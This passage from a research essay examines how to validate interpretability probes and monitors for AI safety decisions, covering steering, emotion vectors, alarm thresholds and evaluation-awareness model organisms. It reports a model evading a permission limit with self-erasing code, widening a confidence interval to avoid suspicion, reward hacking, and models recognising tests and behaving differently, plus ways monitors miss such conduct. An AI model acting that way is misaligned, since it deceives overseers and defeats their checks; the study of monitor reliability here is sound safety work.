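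Laubrock also transferred internal states between versions of each model. When the original model received the fine-tuned model's layer 16 states at the tokens after the statement, the AUROC of its answers rose from 0.67 to 0.99 in OLMo 2 and from 0.27 to 1.00 in Apertus. This fits the idea that the original models represented the truth but did not use it correctly when answering. In OLMo 2, however, transferring only the states at the statement's own tokens at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement, so fine-tuning had also changed how the model represented negated statements.

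A small amount of training can change how well a model's answers match the facts. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of whether a person or an AI had written a news text. On other newspaper texts, the model's answers then had an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.48 after training on random labels. On chat messages, the AUROC was lower with correct labels (0.34) than with random ones (0.44). The features that distinguished AI-written news did not identify AI-written chat in the same way.

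In *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, Hsu, Chou and Chen found a gap between models' internal structure and their behaviour for psychological traits. They gave 14 models the answers of 272 people to one questionnaire and had the models predict the same people's answers to six others. The models reproduced the pattern of correlations between people's questionnaire scores but tended to exaggerate it. When Hsu and colleagues compared activations with answers, they found that the correlations were scaled, relative to the human data, by a factor of 1.38 to 1.77 in the activations and 0.53 to 1.53 in the answers. They call this gap "readout attenuation", where "readout" means the model's own conversion of its internal states into answers.

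Part of the exaggeration in the activations could come from the probes. Hsu and colleagues used artificial data of known structure to estimate that the probes contribute a factor of about 1.3, and they report that the range across models remained after they subtracted this factor. Models with a stronger internal geometry also exaggerated more in their answers, with a correlation of 0.68. The sample was 14 models from two families, and the usual 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.23 to 0.89. The evidence supports a link between internal structure and behaviour, but it is too imprecise to calibrate one against the other.

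For deception or awareness of being tested, researchers rarely have facts as clear as the location of Bokaro. They can instead compare readouts on a model in which they have planted a known behaviour. The criterion they use must also match the construct they want to measure. Labels for whether a conversation contains a lie will favour a readout of occurrence, and labels for how much of it is deceptive will favour a readout of amount.

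### Vectors that read and vectors that write

Researchers also try to settle disagreements with interventions, such as steering the model along a probe's direction to see whether the output shows more of the concept. Steering cannot settle whether to use the mean or the maximum of one probe's scores, because both use the same direction w.

A variant of steering could help test whether a model responds more to the maximum token score or to the mean. In a ten-token text, one could raise a single token's score by 5 or every token's score by 0.5. Both changes raise the mean by 0.5, but the first usually raises the maximum much more. If only the first changed the model's behaviour, that would be evidence that the model responds more to the maximum, though a person might still have good reason to measure the mean.

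Steering can compare probes that have different directions, but it assumes that a direction that reads a concept should also write it. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (Gangloff, 2026) tested this assumption on 201 mathematical concepts and 48 emotions. For each concept, a language model wrote up to 90 texts. The reading vector is the mean activation at the last token of these texts, minus the average over all concepts. The writing vector is the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce the concept's name.

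In two models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, the median cosine similarity between a mathematical concept's reading and writing vectors was 0.02 and 0.01. Two unrelated directions would typically differ from zero by about as much. For emotions, the average was 0.06 and 0.09. To a first approximation,

push along the writing vector = steering strength × cosine similarity

so a reading vector with a similarity of 0.01 has to be 100 times as strong as the writing vector to promote the name equally. The text becomes incoherent long before that. For emotions the factor is only 11 to 18, which helps to explain why steering has worked better for them.

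Steering can also shift a probe's score without visibly changing the text. In one of Gangloff's tests, inserting a single sentence about a concept raised the concept's score by 0.15 standard deviations, and a language-model judge detected the difference. Steering raised the score by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge detected no change. Researchers who check a steering experiment with the same probe that supplied the direction may therefore find an effect that no reader would notice.

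Gangloff instead compared the vectors with mathematical definitions. Every abelian group is a group, but not vice versa, so a good measure should identify "group" as the broader concept. The reading vectors reflected how closely two concepts were related, but not which one included the other. They were also poor at identifying examples of a concept, with average AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.67.

A different readout did much better. Gangloff asked questions such as whether a given object is an abelian group, recorded activations at the token that names the object, and subtracted the average activation for objects that are not examples of the concept. The resulting directions scored 0.82 to 0.89 on questions about new objects, but they still failed most of the hardest comparisons, in which two objects differ only in the property that defines the concept. The improvement shows that the models had information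 the first readout missed because of its texts, its token position and what it subtracted.

This supports a version of the two-construct position. Gangloff suggests that emotions usually spread over a whole text, whereas mathematical information sits at the tokens that name particular objects. If so, the right position to read would depend on the kind of concept. One could test this by trying every combination of texts, positions and subtractions on several kinds of concept.

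Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found an even larger gap between detecting a concept and steering with it. They asked Gemma 2-2B about real places and fictional ones such as "Norlandia". A probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000, but steering along the difference-of-means direction made the model produce more invented answers instead of admissions of ignorance. A second direction, built from the model's output vocabulary, also separated the questions almost perfectly, and steering along it reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.11.

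The second direction does better on a steering test, but both readouts are right about whether the model distinguishes real places from invented ones. Geometry can't be used to predict which direction will steer better, since Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between the direction that detects a behaviour and the one that controls it did not show which behaviours they could steer. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a similar separation among the individual numbers in the activation vector, where those that best detect a concept barely overlap with those that best produce it.

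Researchers must also choose how to measure success. *From Stories to Features* (2026) reports that stronger steering of Qwen3-8B increased the share of words associated with the target concept from 2.26% to 3.99%, but cautions that more such words do not by themselves make a steered response better.

### Outcomes with no room to move

An intervention can also appear to fail because the outcome is already near its maximum or minimum. Suppose an intervention adds 2 to the log-odds of refusal, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of refusing to the probability of complying. This would raise a refusal rate of 50% to 88%, but it would raise a rate of 99% only to 99.9%, and an experiment with 50 prompts would probably not detect that change.

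*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes several such failures from one research programme on refusal. In one experiment, the researcher supplied the opening passage of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. When the passage argued that a request was harmful, the model refused all seven harmless requests, but when it argued that a request was acceptable, the model still refused all seven harmful ones. Reasoning seemed able to push the model only towards refusal.

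But the harmful requests were at the ceiling, whereas the harmless ones had plenty of room to change. When given increasingly strong passages in favour of complying, the model changed its answer on six of ten harmful requests, and on five of ten in a repeat. The original result of zero out of seven was also weak evidence, since it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 43%.

Ceilings can produce erratic results as well as null ones. When Reblitz-Richardson swapped the internal states of paired requests in Llama-3.1-8B, the effects on refusal varied widely in both directions because the model already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests. The same swap had a consistent effect on the model's moral judgements, so the swap itself was working. When an intervention has a null or erratic effect on one outcome, it is therefore useful to check a second outcome that it should also affect.

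The result of an intervention also depends on the layer. At layer 16, adding harmful content seemed to affect Llama's refusals far more than removing it did. At layer 12 this difference disappeared, apparently because Llama's answer was already determined before layer 16. An intervention on a late layer can therefore miss information that the model used earlier.

Large effects need checking too. In a later control test, pushing Llama along a "harm" direction changed none of its replies, while some random directions of the same length changed more than 60%. Many of Llama's decisions were close to the boundary, so almost any disruption could change them. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) reports a similar false positive from a transfer experiment. Moving an attention head's activation from a time-addition prompt to a time-subtraction prompt raised the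 log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. An activation from a prompt that required the same operation as the target raised it by 1.338, so the transfer carried general context, not the instruction to add.

Reblitz-Richardson's examples come from four models and often involve ten or fewer prompts, so we can't infer how common these failures are. But they show that an intervention can settle a disagreement between readouts only if researchers use prompts whose outcome can move both ways, compare the intervention with random directions, and test it at more than one layer.

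### Emotion probes and autoencoder features

Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, used two quite different instruments that could disagree: a sparse autoencoder and a set of 171 emotion vectors. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) developed the vectors on an earlier Claude model in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out that Anthropic did not report results from both instruments for some of the most important episodes.

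| Episodes | Emotion vectors reported | Autoencoder features reported |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions during a task | Yes | Yes |
| Concealing a violation | No | Yes |
| Repeated failure followed by reward hacking | Yes | No |

In one concealment episode, the model got around a permission limit with code that erased itself. In another, it widened a confidence interval so that its answer would look less suspicious. Features with labels such as "concealment" and "avoiding suspicion" were active in these episodes.

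Peiris sets out two explanations for the published results. The first is that the model has states that function like emotions and drive its behaviour, so that something like desperation leads it to cheat. The second is that the model represents its situation, for example that it has few options left or that somebody is monitoring it, and the emotion vectors respond because people describe such situations in emotional language. When the desperation score falls after the model finds a way to cheat, the drop reflects relief under the first explanation and a change of situation under the second.

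Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on the concealment episodes, and notes that Anthropic may already have the results. If the emotion scores stayed flat while the concealment features were active, Peiris would conclude that the emotion vectors cannot detect the structure relevant to safety. Both instruments could still be working correctly, because they would measure different constructs, but a monitor that used only emotion probes would miss the concealment.

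That conclusion would need some of the checks described above. Averaging the emotion scores over a long episode could hide a brief peak, so researchers would have to report scores token by token. They would also need to show that the probes can respond in this setting. The self-erasing code episode offers a way to check this, because another tool, which translates activations into words, produced the phrase "escalating excitement" while the model was building the exploit. Emotion scores that rose in that phase and went flat during the concealment would be much more informative than scores that stayed flat throughout.

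The autoencoder's labels need testing too. A feature labelled "concealment" might respond to any code that deletes files, including code that hides nothing. Running both instruments on similar episodes without a violation would show whether the feature responds to concealment or only to the actions that accompany it.

Flat emotion scores would also leave part of Peiris's question open, since the model could conceal things without any emotion-like state and still cheat because of one. Changes in the scores would not show that emotions caused the concealment, because the situational explanation also predicts changes whenever people would describe the situation in emotional terms.

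Peiris suggests an easier test: measuring the cosine similarity between the concealment features and the emotion vectors. For a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code", the ten closest emotion vectors had similarities of about 0.13. Low similarities for the concealment features would be weaker evidence than flat scores, because Galeone and colleagues found two detectors with a similarity of only 0.11 to each other, even though both detected invented places nearly perfectly.

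## When is a probe reading good enough for a safety decision?

Developers can use a probe to pick out conversations for review, to compare two models or versions of a model, or to argue that a model lacks some property, such as awareness of being tested. A probe that is good enough for one of these uses can be useless for another.

| Use | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Flagging conversations | Detection and false-alarm rates at the threshold in use, on realistic traffic |
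| Comparing models or versions | Scores that mean the same thing in both, from enough different prompts |
| Declaring a concept absent | Proof that the probe would have detected the concept if it were there |

### Flagging conversations

Monitoring depends least on what a probe's score means, because a person or another model can check each flagged conversation, but it depends heavily on the probe's error rates. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages at a threshold set to flag at most 5% of a challenging set of harmless agent records. A language model that read the text caught 72.7%. In a replay of attacks on the monitored model, counting every attack flagged by the end of the response as blocked reduced the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%.

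A high AUROC doesn't guarantee rates like these. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes on an agent that received malicious instructions hidden in its tool results. The agent attempted each task up to ten times. A mean-pooled probe ranked the individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.922. But at a threshold meant to allow false alarms on 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent had obeyed the malicious instructions at least once.

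The false alarm rate also depends on whether an operator counts attempts or whole tasks. If each harmless attempt has a 5% chance of raising an alarm and the attempts are independent, a task with ten attempts has about a 40% chance of raising at least one. An operator who reviews whole tasks therefore has to set the threshold using the false alarm rate per task.

Showing with 95% confidence that a probe's false-alarm rate is at most 5% takes more data than many studies have. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless tasks. The true false-alarm rate will exceed 5% only if all m scores fall below the level that 5% of harmless tasks exceed, which has a probability of 0.95^m. This probability drops below 5% at m = 59. The same calculation gives 299 harmless tasks for a false-alarm rate of 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. One of Gao's four test settings had only 23 harmless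 tasks, too few to justify a threshold even for a 5% rate, although the probe's AUROC there was 0.874.

### When true cases are rare

Suppose a probe detects 80% of true cases and falsely flags 1% of other conversations, and one conversation in 10,000 is a true case. A million conversations would give these results.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
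| Other conversations | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 80 of the 10,079 flags, or 0.8%, are correct. On a benchmark where half the conversations are true cases, 98.8% of the same probe's flags would be correct. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) makes this point about benchmarks in general, which contain far more misuse than real traffic.

The probe is still useful as a first filter. Its flagged set of 10,079 conversations contains 80 true cases, while a random sample of the same size would contain about one. Suppose a slower classifier then checks only the flagged conversations, catching 90% of the true cases and wrongly confirming 1% of the others. It confirms 72 true cases and about 100 false ones, so about 42% of the final flags are correct, and it reads only 1% of the traffic. In practice the slower classifier's false-alarm rate would probably be higher than 1%,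 because harmless conversations that trigger the probe tend to resemble harmful ones.

Kramár and colleagues tested a related arrangement that uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the cases in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. The combination can cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every case.

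A filter like this works if the second check is practical and the operator can accept the cases the probe misses. It would be a bad basis for suspending accounts automatically, since it would suspend about 125 innocent users for every guilty one.

It is also a bad basis for estimating how common true cases are. If D is the detection rate, F the false-alarm rate and p the true share of cases, then

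flagged share = F + (D − F) × p

In the example, the flagged share is 1.008% and p is 0.01%. An analyst can solve for p from the flagged share, but a small error in F makes the estimate badly wrong. Using 0.9% for F instead of 1% gives an estimate of 0.14%, about 14 times the true value, and using 1.1% gives a negative number.

### Comparing models or versions

The same formula shows why a probe that flags well can still be poor at comparing models. If fine-tuning raises F from 1% to 1.5%, the flagged share rises by half even though true cases are no more common. A developer therefore has to show that D and F are similar in both versions of the model, which is a practical form of measurement invariance. The developer also has to sample several prompts for building the probe, because Noël found that a single pair of framings gave almost no reliable information about how the Qwen2.5 models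 rank.

Two reasonable measures can also move in opposite directions between versions of a model. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. The share of evaluations in which the model spontaneously mentioned being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, but the share it identified as evaluations when asked afterwards rose from 12.5% to 45.5%. Someone who counted only spontaneous mentions might have reported that the new version was less aware of tests. The later answers don't establish that it was more aware, since the question may lead the model to recognize a test it hadn't recognized at the time.

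### Declaring a concept absent

A low score can mean that a model lacks a concept, but it can also mean that the texts did not evoke the concept, that the probe used the wrong layer or tokens, that averaging diluted the signal, or that the model represents the concept in a form that a linear probe can't extract. A researcher has to rule out these other explanations before claiming that the concept is absent.

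If a probe flags none of 3,000 independent transcripts, we can be 95% confident that it flags at most about 0.1% of such transcripts. Dividing that bound by the probe's detection rate gives an upper limit on how common the concept is.

| Detection rate | Highest rate of the concept consistent with no flags |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| Unknown | No limit |

More transcripts can't replace knowing the probe's detection rate. Gao's mean-pooled probe flagged none of the 38 positive tasks, so its failure to flag a new task would be very little evidence that the task is negative.

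This makes absence the hardest of the three claims to support. An operator who flags conversations can find mistakes by reviewing the flagged conversations and a sample of the unflagged ones. But to measure a detection rate, researchers need examples in which the concept is known to be present, and if the claim is that a model lacks the concept, it is disputed whether any such examples exist. Labels on the texts don't help, because a model can process a test question without representing it as a test.

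### Ten probes on a model trained to signal awareness

One way to get known positives is to train a model to have the property. Researchers call such a model a model organism. Donnelly and colleagues built one from Qwen3.5-27B that puts a section sign (§) in its answer when it believes it is being evaluated.

They first trained the model on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional company whose models behave this way. They then trained it on edited examples to stop mentioning evaluation or the sign in its reasoning. With a system prompt that identified it as one of the company's models, it produced the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in 14.8% of ordinary user conversations. Adding that the interaction was not an evaluation cut the rate below 1% on every dataset tested this way, so the sign depends on more than the format of a question.

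Donnelly and colleagues fitted ten linear probes to the original Qwen model, so that nothing about the sign could influence the probes. Four were differences of means between prompts that describe a test and prompts that describe real use. The other six came from the original model's reasoning, which a language-model judge had labelled for remarks about the user's intention to test the model, remarks about test-like questions, or either. Each of these three labels had one difference-of-means probe and one trained classifier. The researchers chose the layers using the same kind of labels.

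They then read the probes at 11 positions in the new model's input, reasoning and response, all before any sign appeared. At ten of these positions they used a single token, and at the other they averaged over ten tokens. The table gives each probe's median AUROC over four datasets for predicting the sign, at the two positions where the best probes did well.

| Probe | Just before the reasoning | Start of the reasoning |
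|---|---|---|
| 16 pairs of prompts | 0.485 | 0.466 |
| 4 of those pairs | 0.553 | 0.489 |
| One pair, from Anthropic | 0.555 | 0.490 |
| One pair, by Donnelly and colleagues | 0.445 | 0.497 |
| Intention to test, difference of means | 0.519 | 0.435 |
| Intention to test, classifier | 0.542 | 0.519 |
| Test-like question, difference of means | 0.642 | 0.641 |
| Test-like question, classifier | 0.477 | 0.503 |
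| Either, difference of means | 0.661 | 0.609 |
| Either, classifier | 0.635 | 0.588 |
| Neutral directions, 95th percentile | 0.692 | 0.662 |

None of the ten beats the threshold set by the neutral directions at either position. That threshold is somewhat strict, because it is a typical 95th percentile for a single dataset, while the probes' scores are medians over four datasets, which vary less. It is also based on only 12 directions. But the probe with the best median AUROC, 0.661, is unreliable regardless of the threshold. Its AUROC was 0.794 on ordinary conversations and 0.850 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, but only 0.512 and 0.527 on two datasets designed to study evaluation awareness.

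The choice between median and mean also matters here. The 16-pair probe has a median of 0.485 but a mean of 0.586, because it reached 0.931 on BBH. The BBH result is hard to interpret, since the first word of the prompt ("Answer" or "Make") predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

Steering along the 16-pair direction worked much better than reading it. Steering one way raised the rate of the sign in ordinary conversations from 14.8% to 37.5%, and steering the other way lowered it to 0.9%. Because this direction controls the sign but doesn't predict it, successful steering can't prove that a probe would have detected the concept. Galeone and colleagues had found the reverse for invented places, where a direction detects them but fails to control what the model says about them.

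Two other tools also gave unreliable results. The best of 22 readouts from the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words, had a median of 0.717. The best readout from an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, had a median of 0.632.

Low scores from any of these probes would therefore not have given a developer good reason to conclude that this model was unaware of being tested. Other probes might still work, since all ten were fitted to the original model and fine-tuning may have changed what their directions measure. The sign is also an imperfect criterion. It correlated 0.42 with the original model's remarks about test-like questions but −0.09 with its remarks about an intention to test it, so an accurate probe for intention might not match the sign.

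### Does the way of planting a property matter?

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods, including synthetic documents, example conversations and preference training, in which a model learns to favour one of two answers. Within each family of models, they adjusted the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often.

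How easily interpretability tools could find a quirk depended heavily on the method used to train it into the model. The most realistic method put the quirk into the data for the model's original preference training. Activation oracles identified the quirk 10.8% of the time in models trained this way, compared with an average of 41.1% across all the trained models. The average was 16.3% for further models that Szablewski and colleagues trained on the outputs of the first ones. The order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training doesn't explain the gaps.

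These results don't transfer directly to probes. Szablewski and colleagues didn't test linear probes, used models with only about a billion parameters, and mostly looked for traces of a quirk in texts unrelated to it. Donnelly and colleagues wanted to detect a state while it was active, which may be easier or harder. Still, the results are a reason not to apply a detection rate from one planted property to properties that arise naturally. A probe that finds a planted property in one model organism might miss the same property in a model that acquired it another way.

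Donnelly and colleagues' negative result has the same limitation because it comes from one model and one training recipe. They consider the setting easy in several respects, since their model relies on conspicuous cues and openly signals its awareness. However, training the model not to discuss evaluation may also have changed the activations the probes relied on. A stronger test would plant the property in several ways and report both the lowest and the average detection rate.

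### Does a good monitor need a theory?

One might object that none of this matters if a monitor predicts well, since spam filters work without a theory of spam. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now measures progress on concrete tasks. That approach supports the objection.

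*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose measured rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They could learn from this that the 0% was misleading without fully understanding what the direction represents.

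The objection is largely right when a probe is used to flag conversations. If traffic is stable and an operator regularly checks a sample, measured error rates are better evidence than any argument about whether the probe measures the intended concept.

But a probe's measured error rates may not hold under new conditions. The mean-pooled probe of Kramár and colleagues worked on short prompts but missed nearly all attacks in very long ones. In Gao's agent tests, one probe had a threshold chosen so that, with 95% confidence, at most 8.9% of harmless tasks would raise an alarm. On new harmless tasks from the same benchmark, 18.7% did. If the old and new tasks had come from the same distribution, the probability of a result at least this bad would have been about 0.2%.

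A theory of what a score measures helps predict which changes will cause trouble. For example, if developers know that a maximum rises with text length, they can anticipate false alarms on long documents before deployment. The pragmatic approach can deal with the same problem by testing more conditions. The two approaches work well together because developers can use the theory to choose which conditions to test, then use the results to check the theory.

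The objection is much weaker for claims that something is absent. If a monitor misses attacks, somebody may eventually notice one. But if a probe wrongly suggests that a model doesn't recognise tests, the test results will look reassuring and there may be no other sign of the error.

### A validity argument for one decision

Suppose a developer runs 500 safety scenarios on an old and a new version of a model, and the new version behaves better. The developer has to decide whether to accept this as an improvement or build less recognisable tests. A probe for evaluation awareness could help. Following Kane's approach, the developer would list every step from the probe scores to the decision and say beforehand what would change if a step failed.

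| Step | What the developer does | What a failure would change |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States that the new version recognises at most 5 percentage points more of the scenarios than the old one | A claim too vague to fail can't support the decision |
| Readout fixed in advance | Records the tokens, pooling rule, layer, threshold and code before scoring the new version | If any of these changes later, the result is exploratory and needs new scenarios |
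| Alternative readouts | Repeats the analysis with other reasonable pooling rules and layers | If the difference exceeds 5 points under some of them, there is no conclusion unless the developer predicted why |
| Baseline | Compares the probe with scrambled labels and with a classifier that sees only the text | If scrambled labels do as well, the developer discards the probe |
| Nuisance checks | Changes format, length and topic while keeping the purpose of the text the same | The claim shrinks to recognition of a format, or the developer refits the probe on balanced data |
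| Comparability | Uses several prompt framings and checks that error rates are similar in both versions | The developer can describe each version but not the difference between them |
| Outside criterion | Plants awareness in copies of both versions by several training methods and measures the detection rate | A low score no longer counts as evidence that the model did not recognise the scenario |

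The text baseline is especially important here. Both versions receive the same scenarios, so a probe that responds only to the scenarios' wording will give both similar scores. The developer would then find no difference, even if the new version recognises tests more often.

The detection rate can also overturn a reassuring result. Suppose the probe flags 10% of the old version's transcripts and 11% of the new version's. Treating the two sets as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2.8 to 4.8 points, just within the limit of 5. But the claim is about recognition, not flags. If the probe detects 40% of the transcripts in which the model recognises a test, and raises false alarms on 5% of the others, then

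difference in recognition = difference in flags / (0.40 − 0.05)

The upper limit becomes 4.8 / 0.35, or about 14 points, and the claim fails. With a detection rate of 95% and the same false-alarm rate, the limit would be 5.3 points, so even then the test would need more scenarios.

If the probe passes every check except the outside criterion, a clear rise in its score would still be a good reason to distrust the new results and build better tests. But the lack of a rise would not be a reason to accept them.

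### How this compares with proposed audit schemes

Gao proposes that every claim about a monitor specify eight things: the target, what other information is available, which cases count as the same and so must not be split between training and test data, the time of the reading, the unit that raises an alarm, the comparison method, the calibration of the threshold, and the cost. The evidence then determines which of three claims a researcher may make.

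| Level | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Representation accessibility | A probe fixed before testing ranks new examples well |
| Restricted predictive value | Activations improve predictions over the information visible at the same moment |
| Alarm-policy validity | A threshold fixed in advance meets its error targets on enough new cases, with costs stated |

A claim stays at the lower level if some of the evidence for the higher one is missing. Two of Gao's four test settings reached restricted predictive value, two reached only representation accessibility, and none reached alarm-policy validity.

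Gao's scheme has stricter requirements than the argument above for thresholds, independent cases and weighing the consequences of errors. The developer's argument should also weigh those consequences, because wrongly accepting a safety test is probably much worse than building an unnecessary new one. But Gao's scheme is for alarms, and it doesn't require trying other pooling rules, testing edits that change only a nuisance, or showing that scores are comparable between models. A probe could therefore reach the highest level and still be unfit for comparing two versions of a model.

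The Mechanistic Validity framework covers the meaning of a score more fully, but its higher grades require interventions that the developer doesn't need for this decision. Barez and colleagues propose a five-dimension framework for mechanistic claims in general. A general framework can supply a list of checks, but the developer still has to choose the 5-point limit and decide what to do if a check fails.
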